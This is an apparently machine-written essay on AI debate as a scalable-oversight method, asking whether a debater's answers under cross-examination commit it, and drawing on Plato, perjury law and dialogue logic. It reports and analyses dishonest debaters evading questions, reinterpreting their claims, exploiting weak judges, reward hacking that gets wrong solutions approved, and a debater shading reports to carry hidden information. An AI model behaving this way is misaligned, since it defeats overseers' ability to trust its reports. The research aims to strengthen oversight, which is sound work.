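# Whether answers under cross-examination commit a debater in AI oversight

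## Debate, judges and the use of questions

Scalable oversight refers to methods by which people, or weaker AI models, supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly. In one such method, debate, two AI systems called debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides who wins. In some versions, a debater also has to answer questions about its own claims, which researchers call cross-examination, after the courtroom practice. A human witness is usually held to their answers afterwards, but it is much less clear that an AI debater is.

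*Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues' account of research at OpenAI in 2019, illustrates the underlying problem with a layperson who hires a physicist. The layperson cannot check the physics and so pays according to how good the answers look. A confident wrong answer therefore earns as much as a careful right one, and takes less work. Training an AI system on human ratings creates much the same incentive, because it strengthens whatever the raters approve of. Once the system knows more physics than the raters do, their approval is a poor guide to whether it is right. The comparison also suggests that researchers can start work before such systems exist, by looking for a scheme that lets a non-expert get honest work out of human experts and then trying it on machines. If no scheme works on the experts, Barnes and colleagues expect trouble with the machines too.

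### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems debate a question and rewarding only the winner. Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, after which a judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

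"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge asking where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the debate had ended before Bob's reply, the judge would have chosen Alaska. The debaters never discuss Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers, and they do not need to. The right answer rests on a large tree of arguments and counterarguments, and a debate follows one branch of it. A good opponent steers towards the branch most damaging to the answer, so an answer that survives there would probably have survived on other branches. This is why a short debate might settle a question whose full argument is far too long for the judge to read, and in an idealised mathematical setting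 it provably can.

Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim, which may hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. It may fail when a judge already believes the falsehood or can't follow the refutation. Irving and colleagues also admit that training a powerful system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. A remedy that rewards both debaters whenever both are honest would need a definition of honesty, which nobody has. Two debaters who are rewarded together could also settle on false statements that sound consistent, whereas zero-sum rewards give each a reason to expose the other.

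There is now some evidence from training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. When the judge scored the solutions with no opponent present, the model learned to get wrong solutions approved: its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers then had the same model play a second role, a critic arguing that the solution was wrong. If a fraction *r* of the judge's votes went to the solver, the solver received *r* and the critic 1 − *r*. Accuracy now peaked at 74.7 per cent, against 72.6 per cent without the critic, and held up as training went on. (Training on the known correct answers reached 77.3 per cent.)

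The gain from debate is modest, and it depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic became long-winded and won almost every time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore lists the exploitation of judges as an open problem for debate training. The solver-and-critic protocol includes no questions, so its success supports debate but does not test cross-examination.

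AI researchers also use the word "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a problem in rounds and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods from debate before a judge. The voting methods aim to improve the group's answers, and there is no judge to persuade.

### Honest and dishonest debaters

An "honest debater" can mean one that defends the right answer or one that says only what it believes is true. In the 2018 design, the two are supposed to coincide, since debaters pick their own answers, both may pick the truth, and neither earns a reward specifically for fooling the judge. Experimenters more often assign one debater the wrong answer to test whether a liar can win.

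A debater may be called dishonest for defending the wrong answer or for saying what it believes to be false, and it can do either without the other. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) studied an "open" form of debate in which one debater argues for whichever answer the same model would give if asked directly. That answer was wrong for 12 per cent of questions about a supplied article, 16 per cent of text questions without an article, and 29 per cent of questions with images. In those cases the debater defends a falsehood without lying. A debater can also lie without defending the wrong answer. In the post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney. The critic may lie, but they still count the protocol as working, because after training they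 keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate.

A debater that is honest in both senses still has some freedom in what it reports. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in a formal model that a debater can argue for the correct verdict, report accurately enough to win, and still shade its reports so that the transcript carries information about an unrelated matter. Even if questions can catch false answers, they would not prevent this.

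### Consultancy

In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate. The consultant in that study had read a science-fiction story and argued for one of two answers to a question about it, with an even chance of having to defend the wrong one. The consultant and the judge, who had not read the story, took turns until the judge felt ready to decide. The consultant had twice as much space as a single debater, so that a round of either protocol contained the same amount of argument.

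Michael and colleagues deliberately gave the consultant an even chance of being assigned the wrong answer. They wanted to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which raters who cannot tell true from false teach a system merely to sound truthful. Such a system might come to argue for false answers unprompted, as the consultant does on instruction. Kenton and colleagues, in their 2024 experiments, suggest that this harsh test makes consultancy a weak baseline that debate can beat rather easily. They also examined a milder version in which the consultant argues for the answer the model itself chooses.

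The judge's questions matter most in consultancy, because no opponent will point out what the judge has missed. But the judge does not fully control the questioning. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the model's answers can steer which questions come next. A consultant that answers one question fully and another vaguely may lead the judge to pursue the vague answer while the real flaw lies elsewhere.

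### Three ways to put a question

Protocols differ in who asks and, more importantly, in how much the answerer knows by the time it has to answer.

| Arrangement | Who asks | Who answers | What the answerer has seen | Who sees the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from the judge | The judge | A debater, or the consultant | The whole exchange so far | Everyone |
| Open questions between opponents | The opposing debater | The debater itself | The whole exchange so far | Everyone |
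| Questions to independent copies | The opposing debater | Other instances of the debater | The debate up to a chosen earlier point, and the question | The questioner, and the judge if a debater quotes it |

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, use "interactive debate" to mean debate in which the judge can ask questions. After each round the judge may ask for a clarification or direct a question at either side, and the question goes into the transcript for all to read. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the debaters could also see the probability the judge currently gave to each answer, so a dishonest debater knew both what worried the judge and how much. Because the dishonest debater often took longer to write, the researchers hid each side's latest speech from the judge until both were in.

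Debaters in American school and college competitions often question their opponents. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, recommends the format of policy debate, in which a three-minute cross-examination follows each opening speech and every speaker both asks and answers questions. A former competitor who now works on AI debate replied under the post that human debate is a poor model, because human debaters present their whole case at the start, whereas the theory of AI debate deals with arguments too large to present in full, so the debaters expand only the parts they disagree on.

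Barnes and colleagues had already tried open questioning with human debaters, and it went badly. In a debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen with uneven density. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand what uneven density meant and asked about something else. The judge found it hard to keep track of which questions still needed answers. A debater who can see where a question leads has good reason to evade it this way, but the judge cannot treat every counter-question as a sign of dishonesty, because an honest debater sometimes needs clarification too.

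A language model, unlike a person, can be run again from an earlier point in the text. The questioner can therefore question an independent copy of the debater as it was just after making a claim, before anyone had objected. The copy has no access to the later debate and cannot exchange information with other copies. The exchange takes place outside the main debate and uses none of the judge's time unless a debater quotes it. Barnes and colleagues argue that this forces a dishonest debater to settle the details of its case in advance or risk contradicting itself in a way its opponent can show.

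An experiment from the 2018 paper suggests that having to commit early hurts a liar. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing a few pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. In one version the liar had to name its false digit before play, and in the other it won if the judge ended up believing any wrong digit. With six pixels, the honest program won 88.9 per cent of games when the liar committed first and 74.4 per cent when it did not. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2 and 59.7 per cent. The liar could choose any false digit in both versions, so the early commitment only took away its chance to choose later. The result may not carry over to answers in words, because a digit has one meaning and a debater who has named it cannot reinterpret it.

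### Whose assertion, what binds, what exposes

An answer in a debate raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whose assertion it is, since the questioner may have chosen most of the words. The second is what commits the answerer to it, so that the answerer must defend it, withdraw it openly or be penalized for contradicting it. The third is how a judge who knows less than the answerer could discover that the answer is false.

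Suppose two debaters argue over whether a warehouse roof can carry solar panels. The dishonest one says it can, relying on an engineer's survey. Its opponent asks whether the survey covered the whole roof, and the dishonest debater says "yes". That debater is ordinarily understood to have asserted that the survey covered the whole roof, even though the opponent supplied the content.

Two turns later, the opponent points out that the east wing was built after the survey. The debater replies that by "the whole roof" it meant the roof as it stood at the time. The debater had made the assertion itself but was not bound by it, because it could wait for the objection before deciding what it had meant. The opponent could have prevented this by asking copies of the debater, taken just after the "yes", whether "the whole roof" included the east wing. If the copies said it did not, the debater would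 give up its support for that part of the roof. If the copies disagreed, the opponent could quote their conflicting answers.

Copies of the debater may all say, falsely, that the survey included the east wing. The debater is then committed to a false answer, but the judge, who has never seen the survey, still can't tell whether it is true. Comparing the date on the survey with the date on the wing's building permit would expose the answer, and this evidence would be just as effective against a debater that had committed itself to nothing.

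## Who is responsible for what is said in questions and answers

The debater in the warehouse example made a claim about the survey just by answering "yes". Plato's *Alcibiades 1*, which W.R.M. Lamb translated in 1927, contains an argument for treating such a claim as the answerer's own. Scholars have disputed whether Plato wrote the dialogue, though this does not affect the argument's merit. *Socrates in Plato's Alcibiades* notes that Nicholas Denyer defended the dialogue's authenticity in 2001.

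### The argument that the answerer is the speaker

Alcibiades intends to advise the Athenian Assembly. Through a series of questions, Socrates gets him to agree that people disagree about justice violently enough to go to war over it, that they therefore do not understand it, and that he has no other source from which he could have learnt about it. Socrates then asks how Alcibiades could be likely to know what is just. Alcibiades replies that, by what Socrates says, it isn't likely. Socrates protests that he has said nothing of the kind and that Alcibiades said it himself. He argues for this in steps:

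1. If Socrates asks which is the greater number, one or two, and by how much, Alcibiades will answer that two is greater by one. Alcibiades is then the one who says so.
2. If Socrates asks which letters are in the name "Socrates" and Alcibiades lists them, Alcibiades is again the speaker.
3. In general, then, when one person asks and another answers, the answerer is the speaker.
4. Throughout the conversation, Socrates has asked and Alcibiades has answered.
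5. In that conversation, someone said that Alcibiades does not know about justice, thinks he does, and means to advise the Athenians about it.
6. Alcibiades therefore said this about himself.

The third step generalises from two questions in which the answerer supplies the content. But in most of his questions about justice, Socrates states something and Alcibiades agrees. Agreeing is still enough to make a claim. If someone left the door open and answers "yes" to "Did you lock the door?", they have said something false, and the person who asked has not. So the principle holds reasonably well for single answers, including answers to leading questions.

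The fifth step is weaker because Alcibiades never gave the conclusion as an answer. Socrates assembled it from several answers, and Alcibiades qualified the last of them with "by what you say". A person can agree to each premise of an argument without stating what follows from them. Alcibiades could still go back and deny that people who fight over justice must fail to understand it, a premise that is hardly obvious. Given his answers, he can either accept the conclusion or take one of them back.

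Socrates also wants to persuade the person answering his questions. When Alcibiades later tells him to do the talking himself, Socrates insists on asking questions, because Alcibiades will be most fully persuaded if he hears himself state the conclusion. In AI debate, the debaters are trying to persuade the judge, so it doesn't matter whether the debater answering the questions is persuaded.

### Leading questions and shared fault

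In Book VI of the *Republic*, Plato has Adeimantus make the case for the answerer. Adeimantus tells Socrates that people with little practice in question and answer feel that each question leads them slightly astray, until their small concessions add up to a large error that contradicts what they said at first. He compares them to weak draughts players whom experts hem in until they have no move left. These answerers cannot say which step was wrong, but they don't believe the conclusion.

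Adeimantus complains about the choice and order of the questions, which the answerer does not control. His complaint has merit even when every answer is sincere. If an answerer is 95 per cent likely to be right on each of ten independent points, the chance that all ten answers are right is only about 60 per cent. A questioner who needs just one mistake can keep asking questions until the answerer makes one. This tactic is useful against a dishonest debater, but a dishonest debater can also use it against an honest one.

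In Book VIII of the *Topics*, a manual for formal contests of question and answer, Aristotle treats the exchange as a shared task that either party can spoil, the questioner by asking contentiously and the answerer by refusing to grant what is evidently so. He says the answerer should distinguish the senses of an ambiguous question at once, but one who overlooked the ambiguity may object later, when the questioner uses the premise in a sense the answerer did not have in mind. This is fair to an honest answerer, but the dishonest debater gave the same excuse about "the whole roof", and a judge who sees only the transcript can't easily tell whether an answerer really missed the ambiguity.

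### Assertion as a commitment

Whether Alcibiades is responsible for the conclusion depends partly on what an assertion is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates descriptive accounts from normative ones, which hold that assertion essentially involves norms. In Robert Brandom's influential normative account, *Making It Explicit* (1994), someone who asserts a claim takes on a duty to justify it if challenged and licenses others to rely on it. Participants in a conversation track what each of them is committed and entitled to, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. According to John MacFarlane, the speaker commits to withdrawing the claim if someone shows it to be untrue, giving grounds for it if someone properly challenges it, and accepting responsibility if someone acts on it and it proves untrue.

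This view explains why saying "yes" is enough to make Alcibiades responsible for a claim. Whoever puts a claim forward as true has to justify it, and Alcibiades put the claim forward by agreeing to it. Socrates only asked, so he doesn't have to justify the answer. The view also fixes the weak step in the argument. On Brandom's account, people are committed to the consequences of what they assert, so Alcibiades has to answer for the conclusion, even though he never stated it, until he withdraws a premise.

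It also has a practical advantage for debate. A speaker can take on a commitment without believing it, as liars do. A judge can therefore hold a debater to its answer without finding out what the debater believes, which would be hard to do with a person and perhaps harder with a language model.

A speaker with a duty to justify a claim may be unable to do so, and may hold to the claim with little support. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) scored the reasoning of nine language models partly on how stable their commitments were. Across 6,778 scored results, stability correlated at 0.49 with the overall sufficiency of a model's reasons, but at only 0.27 with the grounds it gave locally. Models that hold their position tend to argue better, but the relationship is weak enough that a judge should not treat firmness as justification.

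### Bronston and the questioner's burden

American perjury law gives the questioner a good deal of responsibility. Samuel Bronston, a film producer, was testifying under oath about his bankrupt company's finances. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. Bronston answered that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but he had also had a personal Swiss account for about five years. The lawyer did not press the point, and prosecutors later charged Bronston with perjury.

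In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), Chief Justice Burger wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that the federal perjury statute does not cover an answer that is literally true but unresponsive, even if the witness meant to mislead and the answer implied something false. Burger reasoned that an unresponsive answer is visibly out of place, so the questioner should notice it and ask again more precisely. *Perjury Cases*, the U.S. Department of Justice's guidance for prosecutors, concludes that juries must consider whether the witness believed his answer was untrue, not whether he intended to mislead. In *United States v. E Cook*, a federal appeals court then applied *Bronston* to a response to a badly phrased question, because it could find no meaningful difference between the two situations.

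*Bronston* should not be read as clearing the witness of responsibility for misleading people. Burger argued that the main protection against unreliable testimony is the opposing lawyer's cross-examination, not criminal punishment. But that protection depends on the lawyer's skill. Bronston's reply sounded like a complete answer, and the lawyer would have had to notice that it was about the company when the question was about Bronston himself.

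American judges also routinely instruct jurors that a lawyer's questions are not evidence. If a lawyer says, "You had an account in Geneva, didn't you?" and the witness says no, the question is not evidence of an account. If the witness says yes, the testimony is the witness's, even though the lawyer's words supply its content. This is consistent with Socrates' view of single answers. An AI judge or a lay judge would need a similar instruction, since a debater could otherwise use questions to suggest facts that it would have to defend if it stated them outright.

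### Difficult cases in AI debate

Suppose the opponent in the warehouse debate asks when the engineer repaired the cracked beam. The question presupposes that a beam cracked and that the engineer repaired it. A debater that answers "in March" accepts both claims and may have to justify them. But if no beam cracked, any date will be wrong, and the questioner is at fault. An honest debater must be able to reject the question, because if the rules allowed only a date in reply, a dishonest questioner could force an honest debater into a false admission.

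The questioner must also be accountable for what its question means. In the discussion under the OpenAI write-up, a commenter, apparently one of the researchers, proposed taking a snapshot of the questioner when it writes a question and defining the question by what that snapshot would say it meant. If the debaters later disagree about what "repaired" covered, they can ask the snapshot. This prevents the questioner from changing the question after seeing the answer.

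The definition has trouble with questions whose content depends on something the questioner does not know. The commenter's example is a question that might amount to "Should I eat potatoes tonight?", depending on what a debater thinks the person should eat. A snapshot of the questioner could not say whether the two questions were equivalent, but it could say whether they would be if the debater favoured potatoes. The commenter was less sure how to define the question that opens the debate, which a human asks, and left open whether its meaning can include things the human does not know at the time.

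A debater can also do what Bronston did. Asked whether an engineer has ever examined the east wing, it could reply that an engineer examined the main hall in March. That would not be perjury. The debate rules that Barnes and colleagues wrote are stricter. Under them, the judge assumes that at least one debater never lies or misleads, so a debater should lose if there is compelling evidence that it has done either. The stricter standard seems reasonable, since the penalty is a loss of reward rather than a prison sentence. But somebody still has to notice that the reply did not answer the question. In debate, an opponent that knows the building can ask again about the east wing, while in consultancy the judge has to notice without help and without knowing which fact is missing.

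A debater that refuses to answer asserts nothing, so the principle from *Alcibiades 1* does not apply. The commitment view is more helpful here because it gives a debater a duty to justify the claims it has already made. A debater neglects that duty if it refuses to answer a question about one of those claims, but it has no such duty when the question is about something else.

Barnes and colleagues consider a debater that is asked whether a claim C is true and replies that C is badly framed. They argue that the debater should not then be able to use C to advance its case, because the opponent can show the judge that reply. The debater can no longer use C, but it has not committed itself to C being false. An honest debater that does not know whether C is true also loses the use of C, and it should, because it could not have vouched for C anyway.

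But a refusal to answer may be a legitimate response to a bad question. Barnes and colleagues hope that the questioner can rephrase the question to address the debater's objection and, if the debater still refuses, quote the exchange as evidence of evasion. This test works well when the objection is that the question presupposes something false. The questioner can first ask, for example, whether any beam cracked, and an honest debater has no reason to avoid that question.

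Responsibility is most divided when the opponent quotes one answer out of many. The OpenAI rules let the opponent put the same question to several copies of the debater and choose which reply to show the judge. Suppose nine copies reply that the survey covered the east wing and one replies that it did not. The debater is responsible for all ten replies, but if the opponent shows only the odd one, the opponent is responsible for the impression that it is typical. Like Bronston, it has said something literally true but misleading. Quoting two conflicting replies is fairer because it supports only the claim that the debater was inconsistent, though the judge may still want to know how often.

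### Whether an AI system can assert anything

All of this assumes that the debater can make assertions, which many philosophers deny. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) collects the arguments on both sides. Several arguments support the view that chatbots can make assertions. Developers train chatbots to be informative, and people use them because they often are. Chatbots also seem to do different things with words, such as asking, warning and pretending. People complain when a chatbot invents a fact but not when it invents a character in a story, which suggests that they take only some of its output as a claim about the world. Chatbots can also usually defend and explain what they have said, avoid immediately contradicting it, and retract it when someone shows it to be unsupported.

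Critics reply that chatbots do not understand their words, or have no beliefs and intentions, or cannot represent what their listeners think. A further objection is that the norms of assertion do not apply to chatbots. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) develop this objection in *AI assertion*. They argue that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A model trained only to predict text does not meet the first requirement. Further training to be correct may change that, but other agents still cannot sanction the model.

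As Williams and Bayne report the argument, a speaker can be sanctioned only if listeners keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it. People can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make it sensitive to their assessments. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that a current chatbot has interests that losing credibility could harm. They compare it to a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses of a button for reporting wrong readings. The thermometer responds to criticism, but it would be odd to say that anyone had punished it or that it had asserted the temperature.

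Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same conclusion by considering how assertion passes on knowledge. He argues that in the central cases a speaker takes the listener's purposes into account and tries to get things right for them, which he calls discursive respect. In a joint activity, such respect demands respect in return. People would therefore owe respect to a chatbot that had discursive respect, and he thinks they do not owe chatbots this. He concludes that present models lack discursive respect and so cannot assert. They may still be useful in the way a reliable clock is, because people can learn from them without being told anything.

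Almotahari's argument fits debate awkwardly. A debater arguing to win is not trying to get things right for the judge, but neither is an evasive witness, and courts hold evasive witnesses to what they say. Almotahari allows for this by claiming that uncooperative speech depends on a background of cooperation. That may explain why a lying human still makes assertions, but not why a judge would need the debater to be cooperative before holding its answers against it.

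Another position is that the system speaks for someone else. Williams and Bayne describe an example from Philip Nickel, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour. She says the words, but he is responsible for the request. Williams and Bayne object that an ordinary chatbot has no one in the father's place, because nobody decided on its particular sentences. The idea works better where an organisation has endorsed the output in advance, as in Green and Michel's example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues more broadly that the output of a system like ChatGPT is not a communication from its creator or its user, because its makers did not design it to convey any particular message.

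The idea that an AI speaks for the company that supplies it is even less plausible in debate. The same company may supply both debaters, with one arguing that the roof can carry the panels and the other that it cannot. If both spoke for the company, it would contradict itself in every such debate. At most, the company has endorsed the procedure and perhaps the verdict.

Other writers do treat model outputs as assertions. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that tells a user a meeting is at 3 p.m. without access to a calendar. On this account, the model has asserted the time and presented itself as being in a position to know it, so its statement is open to criticism even if the time happens to be right. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people who accept a model's word on some subjects need a principled reason for refusing to treat its statements on others,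 such as its own inner states, as testimony. They need not believe those statements, but they should evaluate them by the same procedures.

Some evidence suggests that models apply a norm of assertion when they judge other speakers. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) asked models which of four utterances a fictional speaker, Robin, could make in each of twelve situations, and compared their judgements with several possible rules. The judgements probably fit a rule that Robin may assert only what she believes, with exceptions for things like reading aloud and teasing. But a model could apply this rule to Robin and still not follow it in a debate.

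Williams and Bayne take a middle position on whether chatbots make assertions. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what they did today has some of the abilities that assertion requires, but only partly. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and think it describes chatbots too, though chatbots have a different mixture of abilities. This seems to fit the evidence better than a flat yes or no, but a designer of debates would still need to know which of those abilities matter.

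### How much of this debate needs

In the thin sense, a debater is responsible for an answer if the answer counts towards its case and a bad answer reduces its reward. The self-correcting thermometer is responsible in roughly this way. Butlin and Viebahn use it as an example of something that falls short of assertion, but someone who wants accurate temperatures has no reason to require more than this kind of responsibility. The same seems true of debate, whose designers want training to make false answers less common. This does not require that losing be bad for the model in any deeper sense.

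Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, also defines accountability in practical terms. An agent is accountable to a forum if the forum can ask it for information about its actions, discuss the information with it and sanction it. Kun thinks much of today's AI fails this test. A debate with questions meets all three conditions, at least during training, when the sanction is loss of reward. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts have long inferred, imputed and even invented intentions when they needed to allocate blame or decide whether an act had legal effect. Following this precedent, a debate protocol can impute a commitment to a debater without making claims about its mind.

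The thin sense even has an advantage when copies of a debater answer the questions. A human witness can reasonably object to being held responsible for what a twin said, but the objection is weaker for a debater, because its copies run on the same trained model and a penalty for their answers changes that model.

A judge can also use the answers without trusting them. If a debater's copies disagree about whether the survey covered the east wing, that is evidence of a problem in the debater's case, just as two clocks showing different times are evidence that one is wrong. This holds even if Almotahari is right and none of the copies asserted anything.

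Responsibility in the thin sense discourages only the falsehoods that the judge penalizes. A person with a conscience might avoid a lie that nobody could detect, but a debater that responds only to reward has no reason to. Barnes and colleagues raise a related worry that their judge, although it favours a completely honest debater over a dishonest one, may not reliably reward a debater for becoming somewhat less dishonest. Without that gradual reward, a model may have trouble learning to be honest at all. A debater that cared about the truth would avoid both problems, but nobody can yet verify that a system does, and if they could, they would need debate much less. It is therefore safer to design the rules for a debater that cares only about winning.

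Holding debaters to their answers is not enough once people act on the verdict. If the warehouse owner installs the panels and the roof collapses, reducing a model's reward compensates nobody, and after training there may be no reward to reduce. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that accountability cannot pass to models, because people assess what models produce but models take no part in keeping score themselves. Even if that is not true of all possible machines, the owner still needs a person or a company to be accountable for the decision to rely on the debate.

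## What makes an answer binding

When the dishonest debater answers "yes", the survey covered the whole warehouse roof, it is committed to that claim whether or not it believes it. It would also be bound in advance if something had fixed the answer, including the meaning of "the whole roof", before the debater knew how the opponent would use it. The answer may also count as evidence against the debater, for instance if the debater later contradicts it and the judge starts to doubt the debater's other claims.

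People often call an answer "binding" without saying whether they mean that the speaker is committed to it, that the judge can hold it against the speaker, or that the speaker fixed it in advance. An answer can be binding in one of these senses but not another. A speaker who withdraws a claim is no longer committed to it, but the judge may still hold it against them. Someone who seals a prediction in an envelope is bound in advance, even though they haven't told anyone the prediction yet.

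### Commitment stores

The philosopher Charles Hamblin, in *Fallacies* (1970), proposed tracking commitments with a running list for each participant, which he called a commitment store. Walton asks whether commitment is a state of mind or something others infer from what a participant says and does, and he attributes the second view to Hamblin. The store is a kind of public persona, which may differ from what the participant thinks. Later formal models also distinguish commitments from beliefs. In the framework Uckelman uses in *Obligationes as Formal Dialogue Systems*, each participant has a set of beliefs and a separate set of commitments, and a move's effect on the commitments depends only on the move and the existing commitments.

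In Hamblin's main system, a statement goes into the speaker's commitment store, and also into the hearer's unless the hearer denies it or declines to commit in the next move. If the hearer asks for a reason, the statement enters the hearer's store only once the hearer accepts one. Saying "no commitment" to a statement removes it from the speaker's own store. Questions also create commitments. If the opponent asks whether the engineer repaired the cracked beam in March or in April, both parties become committed to the repair having happened in one of those months, unless the debater rejects this at once.

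The table applies these rules to a short exchange about the warehouse, following only the debater's store.

| Line | Move | The debater's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The debater states that the survey covered the whole roof. | The survey covered the whole roof. |
| 2 | The opponent states that builders added the east wing after the survey. | The survey covered the whole roof. (The opponent's statement will join it unless the debater objects in its next move.) |
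| 3 | The debater states that an inspector approved the east wing. | The survey covered the whole roof. Builders added the east wing after the survey. An inspector approved the east wing. |
| 4 | The opponent objects that the first two statements conflict and asks the debater to give one up. | The same three statements. |
| 5 | The debater withdraws its claim about the whole roof. | Builders added the east wing after the survey. An inspector approved the east wing. |

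The debater accepted a damaging fact at line 3 by changing the subject, because this rule treats silence as acceptance. The rule may suit two people talking at leisure, but it would be risky in AI debate, where an opponent could make forty claims in one turn and commit the debater to any it overlooked.

The store contains a conflict after line 3. The rules do not prevent this, but Hamblin gave participants a move for demanding that the other side resolve a contradiction. By line 5 the store no longer contains the conflict or any record that the debater claimed the survey covered the whole roof. A judge who saw only the final store would think the debater had been right all along, so the judge also needs the transcript.

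At line 5, the debater could also have kept all three statements by reinterpreting "the whole roof", because a commitment store holds sentences and someone still has to decide what they mean.

### Withdrawing an answer

A debater that can withdraw claims freely can try out a falsehood and drop it when the opponent objects. But if withdrawal is never allowed, an honest debater that makes a mistake has to keep defending it. Krabbe (1999), in *The problem of retraction in critical discussion*, looks for a model of dialogue that permits withdrawals where they are reasonable or even required, and penalises or bans them where they would disrupt the discussion. One type of solution he describes lets the rules vary with the type of dialogue and the type of commitment.

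*Commitment in Dialogue* (Walton and Krabbe, 1995) sets out two sets of rules. In permissive persuasion dialogue, participants may take back a concession, but they may have to take back others with it. For example, someone who withdraws the conclusion that a survey missed the east wing must also withdraw either the claim that the survey predates the wing or the claim that a survey cannot cover a wing built after it. In rigorous persuasion dialogue, participants cannot take back concessions and have much less choice of reply. Walton and Krabbe also allow a permissive discussion to contain a rigorous stretch. An AI debate could do the same by letting debaters revise their cases except while the opponent is questioning them about one definition.

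Walton and Krabbe distinguish asserting a claim from conceding it. Someone who asserts a claim has to defend it on request, while someone who concedes it only lets the other side use it as a premise. So saying "yes" doesn't always create a duty to justify the answer. A debater that says "yes" when asked whether it rained on the day of the survey has probably just conceded a point that doesn't matter to its case. But its case does depend on whether the survey covered the roof, so if it says "yes" to that question, it should have to defend the answer.

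The penalty for withdrawing a claim should depend on how often the opponent catches false ones. Suppose the opponent catches a false claim with probability *p*. The debater gains *g* if the claim is not caught, and loses *c* for withdrawing it if it is. Making a false claim then benefits the debater on average whenever (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pc*. If there is no penalty, this is true unless the opponent catches every false claim. If the opponent catches one in four, the penalty has to be at least three times the gain to remove the benefit.

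An honest debater would pay the same price for its mistakes, which seems unfair, but the rules could charge less for a correction that nobody prompted. American federal law does something similar for witnesses. One of the perjury statutes bars prosecution of a witness who admits to a falsehood in the same proceeding, if it has not yet substantially affected the proceeding or it has not yet become obvious that someone will expose it. (Most courts have required both.)

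### Debating contests and courts

Answers in cross-examination are binding by convention in American policy debate. A team might ask which government agency would carry out its opponents' plan, then build its next speech on the answer. If the opponents could name a different agency afterwards, that work would be wasted. The convention mainly protects a questioner who relies on an answer, and it does so equally well when the answer is false.

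Not every judge treats cross-examination answers as binding. Some pay little attention to cross-examination and count an answer only if a speaker repeats it in a later speech. Others let a team correct an honest slip. An AI debate would need to set a rule beforehand, since a debater trained under one judge's convention might do badly under another's.

American civil courts treat some answers as binding and others only as evidence. Suppose the warehouse owner sues the engineering firm, and the firm formally admits, in reply to a written request, that its survey left out the east wing. The court treats the fact as settled by this judicial admission, and the firm cannot offer evidence against it unless the judge lets it withdraw the admission. The judge may allow the withdrawal if it would help to decide the case on its merits and would not unfairly harm the owner. The admission cannot be used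 against the firm in any other case.

Suppose a roofer with no stake in the case testifies that the engineer did examine the east wing, and the owner's lawyer produces a letter in which the roofer wrote the opposite. The letter is a prior inconsistent statement, which jurors may ordinarily use only to decide how far to trust the roofer. If he had instead made the statement under oath at a hearing or deposition, federal rules would also let jurors treat it as proof that the engineer did not examine the east wing. The roofer is not bound by the earlier statement in either case. He can explain the discrepancy and stand by his testimony, and the jury may believe him.

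The AI proposal is modeled on cross-examination, but the answers a witness gives there usually do not bind in the strict sense. The nearest thing to an exception is that federal judges, when deciding whether a case needs a trial, often disregard a party's written statement if it contradicts, without explanation, what the party said under questioning.

A judicial admission saves time, but the court has to accept it even if it is mistaken. That is tolerable in a private dispute, where each side looks after its own interests. It is less acceptable in AI debate, which is meant to find the right answer, because an honest debater's slip could settle the matter wrongly. It seems better to treat most answers about the world as evidence and to bind debaters strictly only on what they mean by their words, since a debater has much less excuse for being mistaken about its own meaning than about the world.

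### Obligationes

Medieval logicians studied commitment through disputations called *obligationes*, for which they wrote rules from the thirteenth century onwards. Uckelman notes that Hamblin cited these as an inspiration for his own systems. An opponent proposes a starting statement, the *positum*, which is typically false. If the respondent accepts it, he has to uphold it until the opponent announces that time is up. Meanwhile, the opponent puts forward further statements, and the respondent grants, denies or doubts each one.

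The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* treats the rules that Walter Burley wrote down in about 1302 as the standard version. Leaving out some refinements, they are:

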